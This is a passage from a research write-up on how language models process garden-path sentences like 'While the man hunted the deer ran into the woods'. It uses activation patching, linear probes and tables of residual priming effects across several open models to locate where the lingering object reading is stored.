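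For NP/S primes, the residue on the same NP/Z targets was only 0.03 nats, though positive in 19 of 22 models. Even a real object in an NP/S sentence had little effect on these targets, so the residue is small partly because the prime and target differ in structure.

### Replacing the noun phrase or the main clause

The next sentence can attend to every word of the prime. Its object preference could come from "the deer", whose states the model computed before "ran", or from "ran into the woods". Ding used activation patching to separate the two:

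1. Run the model on the garden-path prime and keep all its states.
2. Run it again, but at every layer replace the states of "the deer" with those from the comma version, where "the deer" is already a subject. Recompute the words that follow.
3. Let the target attend to the second run's states at "the deer", at "ran into the woods", or at both, and to the original states everywhere else.
4. Do the same with the "slept" sentences and recompute the contrast. This subtracts effects that come merely from importing information about a comma.

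The table gives the percentage of the residue that remained in each of the nine models.

| Model | Residue before patching (nats) | Left after replacing "the deer" | Left after replacing "ran into the woods" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.46 | 65% | 85% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.49 | 50% | 74% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.82 | 39% | 83% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 40% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | 14% | 134% |
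| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.09 | 28% | 103% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.95 | 71% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.61 | 1% | 194% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.52 | 1% | 189% |

Pooled over the models, replacing the noun phrase left 37% of the residue and replacing the main clause left 101%. Ding had predicted that replacing the noun phrase would leave at most half of the residue, and less than replacing the main clause would. This prediction held in seven of the nine models.

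The 1% figure for the two largest models is uncertain, and up to about a fifth of the residue could remain. It also doesn't mean that "the deer" accounts for the whole effect. In these models, the residue nearly doubled when the original main-clause states were replaced, so those states had been reducing it. Replacing both parts left 32% to 67% of the residue across models. Some of the object preference must therefore come from elsewhere, probably from "hunted", whose states neither replacement changes. When only the noun phrase is replaced, this remainder and the opposing effect of the main clause may roughly cancel out.

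Further tests make it unlikely that the patching reduced the residue merely by disturbing the model's states. Ding replaced the states of "the deer" with states for the same words in the same garden-path sentence, but after an extra opening sentence, "It was a quiet morning." In seven models, 70% to 111% of the residue remained. When the new states came from "While the man slept the deer", which has no comma, only 4% to 47% remained. The reduction thus depends on whether "the deer" could be an object in the sentence that supplies the new states.

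The amount of residue left also depended on the layer where the replacement started. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, starting a quarter of the way up the network left 51% of the residue, and starting halfway up left all of it. Results for Mistral-7B were almost the same. The models therefore seem to use what the lower and middle layers contain at "the deer" when they process later text.

### What the states of the noun phrase contain

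Ding trained a linear probe to distinguish the noun phrase in "While the man hunted the deer it ran" from the one in "While the man slept the deer ran". The probe then classified noun phrases in sentences with commas as objects or subjects, with 96% to 99% accuracy in seven models. In training, only the verb indicated that a noun phrase was a subject, whereas the comma indicates this in "While the man hunted, the deer ran". The probe's success suggests that the states encode something common to both cues.

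At "deer", however, the words so far are still ambiguous, and the state is the same whether "it ran" or "ran" follows. The probe therefore learns to distinguish a noun phrase that is probably an object from one that must be a subject, and its "object" label does not show that the state contains only the object reading.

To test whether the models use this difference when processing later text, Ding shifted the state of "the deer" in the middle half of the layers, moving it to the subject average along the direction between the average states of the two kinds of noun phrase. This left 50% to 92% of the residue, while equally large shifts in random directions left 42% to 83%. The role direction removed more of the residue than the random ones in only three of the seven models. A direction computed from sentences with commas removed more than random in all seven, but it also encodes the presence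 of a comma.

Ding concludes that the object reading is spread over more than one direction. The result is also a reason for caution about edits of this kind, because random shifts alone could remove more than half of the effect. The experiments that replace whole states are stronger evidence because they insert states that the model computes from real text.

### An opposite effect from the later words

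A garden-path sentence also gives the model an example of a noun phrase that turned out to be a subject, which could make the next garden path less surprising. Ding measured the surprisal of "cried" after "While the nurse washed the baby" and computed the same double difference as before. A lingering object reading should raise this surprisal, while adaptation to the correct structure should lower it. The average effect was only 0.05 nats, but some models showed a reliable positive effect and others a reliable negative one.

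Two properties of the prime help to separate these influences. The object reading should be stronger when, after the ambiguous verb, the model gives "the" a high probability compared with a comma. Adaptation should be stronger when the disambiguating word is more surprising. On the main set, the contrast in $S$ increased with the relative probability of "the" in all 22 models and decreased with how surprising the disambiguating word was in 21.

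In a more controlled test, Ding kept "While the man hunted the deer" fixed and varied only the continuation. More surprising disambiguating words lowered the contrast in three models and had almost no effect in two others, as Ding had predicted. The states of "the deer" are the same with every continuation, so the difference must come from later states. Consistent with this, patching in replacements for the main-clause states raised the contrast in $S$ by 0.22 to 2.00 nats, while replacing the noun phrase states lowered it by 0.26 to 1.11.

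Several other predictions failed. On the held-out sentences, the relation with surprise at the disambiguating word held in 9 of 15 models, and the relation with object expectation held in only 6. Neither relation appeared for NP/S sentences, and only the relation with surprise appeared for MV/RR sentences, in 6 of 9 models. The evidence for the adaptation is therefore strongest for NP/Z sentences. Ding suggests that the adaptation is absent in NP/S sentences because the noun phrase stays inside the verb's complement, so the model has less to undo.

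Ding also tried to strengthen the object reading by adding context, such as "The man had been tracking the deer since dawn." The test counted only if the expectation of an object rose in more than 70% of the sentence families. It rose in 48% to 64%, so the causal evidence for the residue comes from changing hidden states, not the text.

### Two analyses at different positions

By the end of the prime, the context contains states at "the deer" that favour reading it as an object and states at "ran into the woods" that favour the correct structure. Both affect how the model processes the next sentence. Ding relates them to the two competing representations that Slattery and colleagues proposed for people.

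This does not show that the model held two parses before "ran". A model that committed fully to the object reading at "deer" and built the correct parse at "ran" would produce the same two effects, without the two analyses competing in one state or any state storing a weight for each. The results also fit a ranked parallel model, because the state at "deer" could contain a weaker subject reading that these experiments do not measure.

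| Model | At "deer" | At "ran" | Later text can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial | object parse only | correct parse | both positions |
| Parallel | both parses, object preferred | correct parse | both positions |

Verbs that require an object could help distinguish the two. If the state at "the deer" fell between those of an unambiguous object and an unambiguous subject, that would suggest some uncertainty at that point. Ding's comparison has no unambiguous objects, because its object examples have the same ambiguous beginning as the garden-path sentences.

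Information from a rejected statement can also persist in the model's states at later words. Ding gave nine models corrected statements such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." In eight of them, the old value still influenced later predictions more than it did in a control where Thursday was the day of a dinner. In six of the nine models, blocking the answer's attention to the old statement did not reduce this influence, but blocking every later position from attending to it did. In these models, the old value therefore reached the answer through the words in between. In the other three, including the 32- and 70-billion-parameter models, the answer depended at least partly on direct access to the old statement. We therefore cannot tell which states carry a rejected analysis just from the fact that it still has an effect.

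### Wrong answers do not track the residue

If one leftover parse caused both wrong answers and priming, sentences with a larger residue should also produce more wrong answers. Ding tested this on Christianson and colleagues' sentences, using ten models that answered the unambiguous control questions correctly. The models answered yes to "Did the man hunt the deer?" more often after the garden-path sentence than after its comma version, and even more often when the ambiguous stretch was long. But across sentences, the correlation between residue size and wrong answers was between −0.30 and 0.15.

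Noise is an unlikely explanation, because when Ding split the data in half, the two halves correlated at 0.77 to 0.98 on each measure. The result is consistent with Hanna and Mueller's finding that Gemma's answers depend on different features from its next-word preferences. It also means that whether the model answers correctly is poor evidence of whether the states of "the deer" are still steering the model towards an object.
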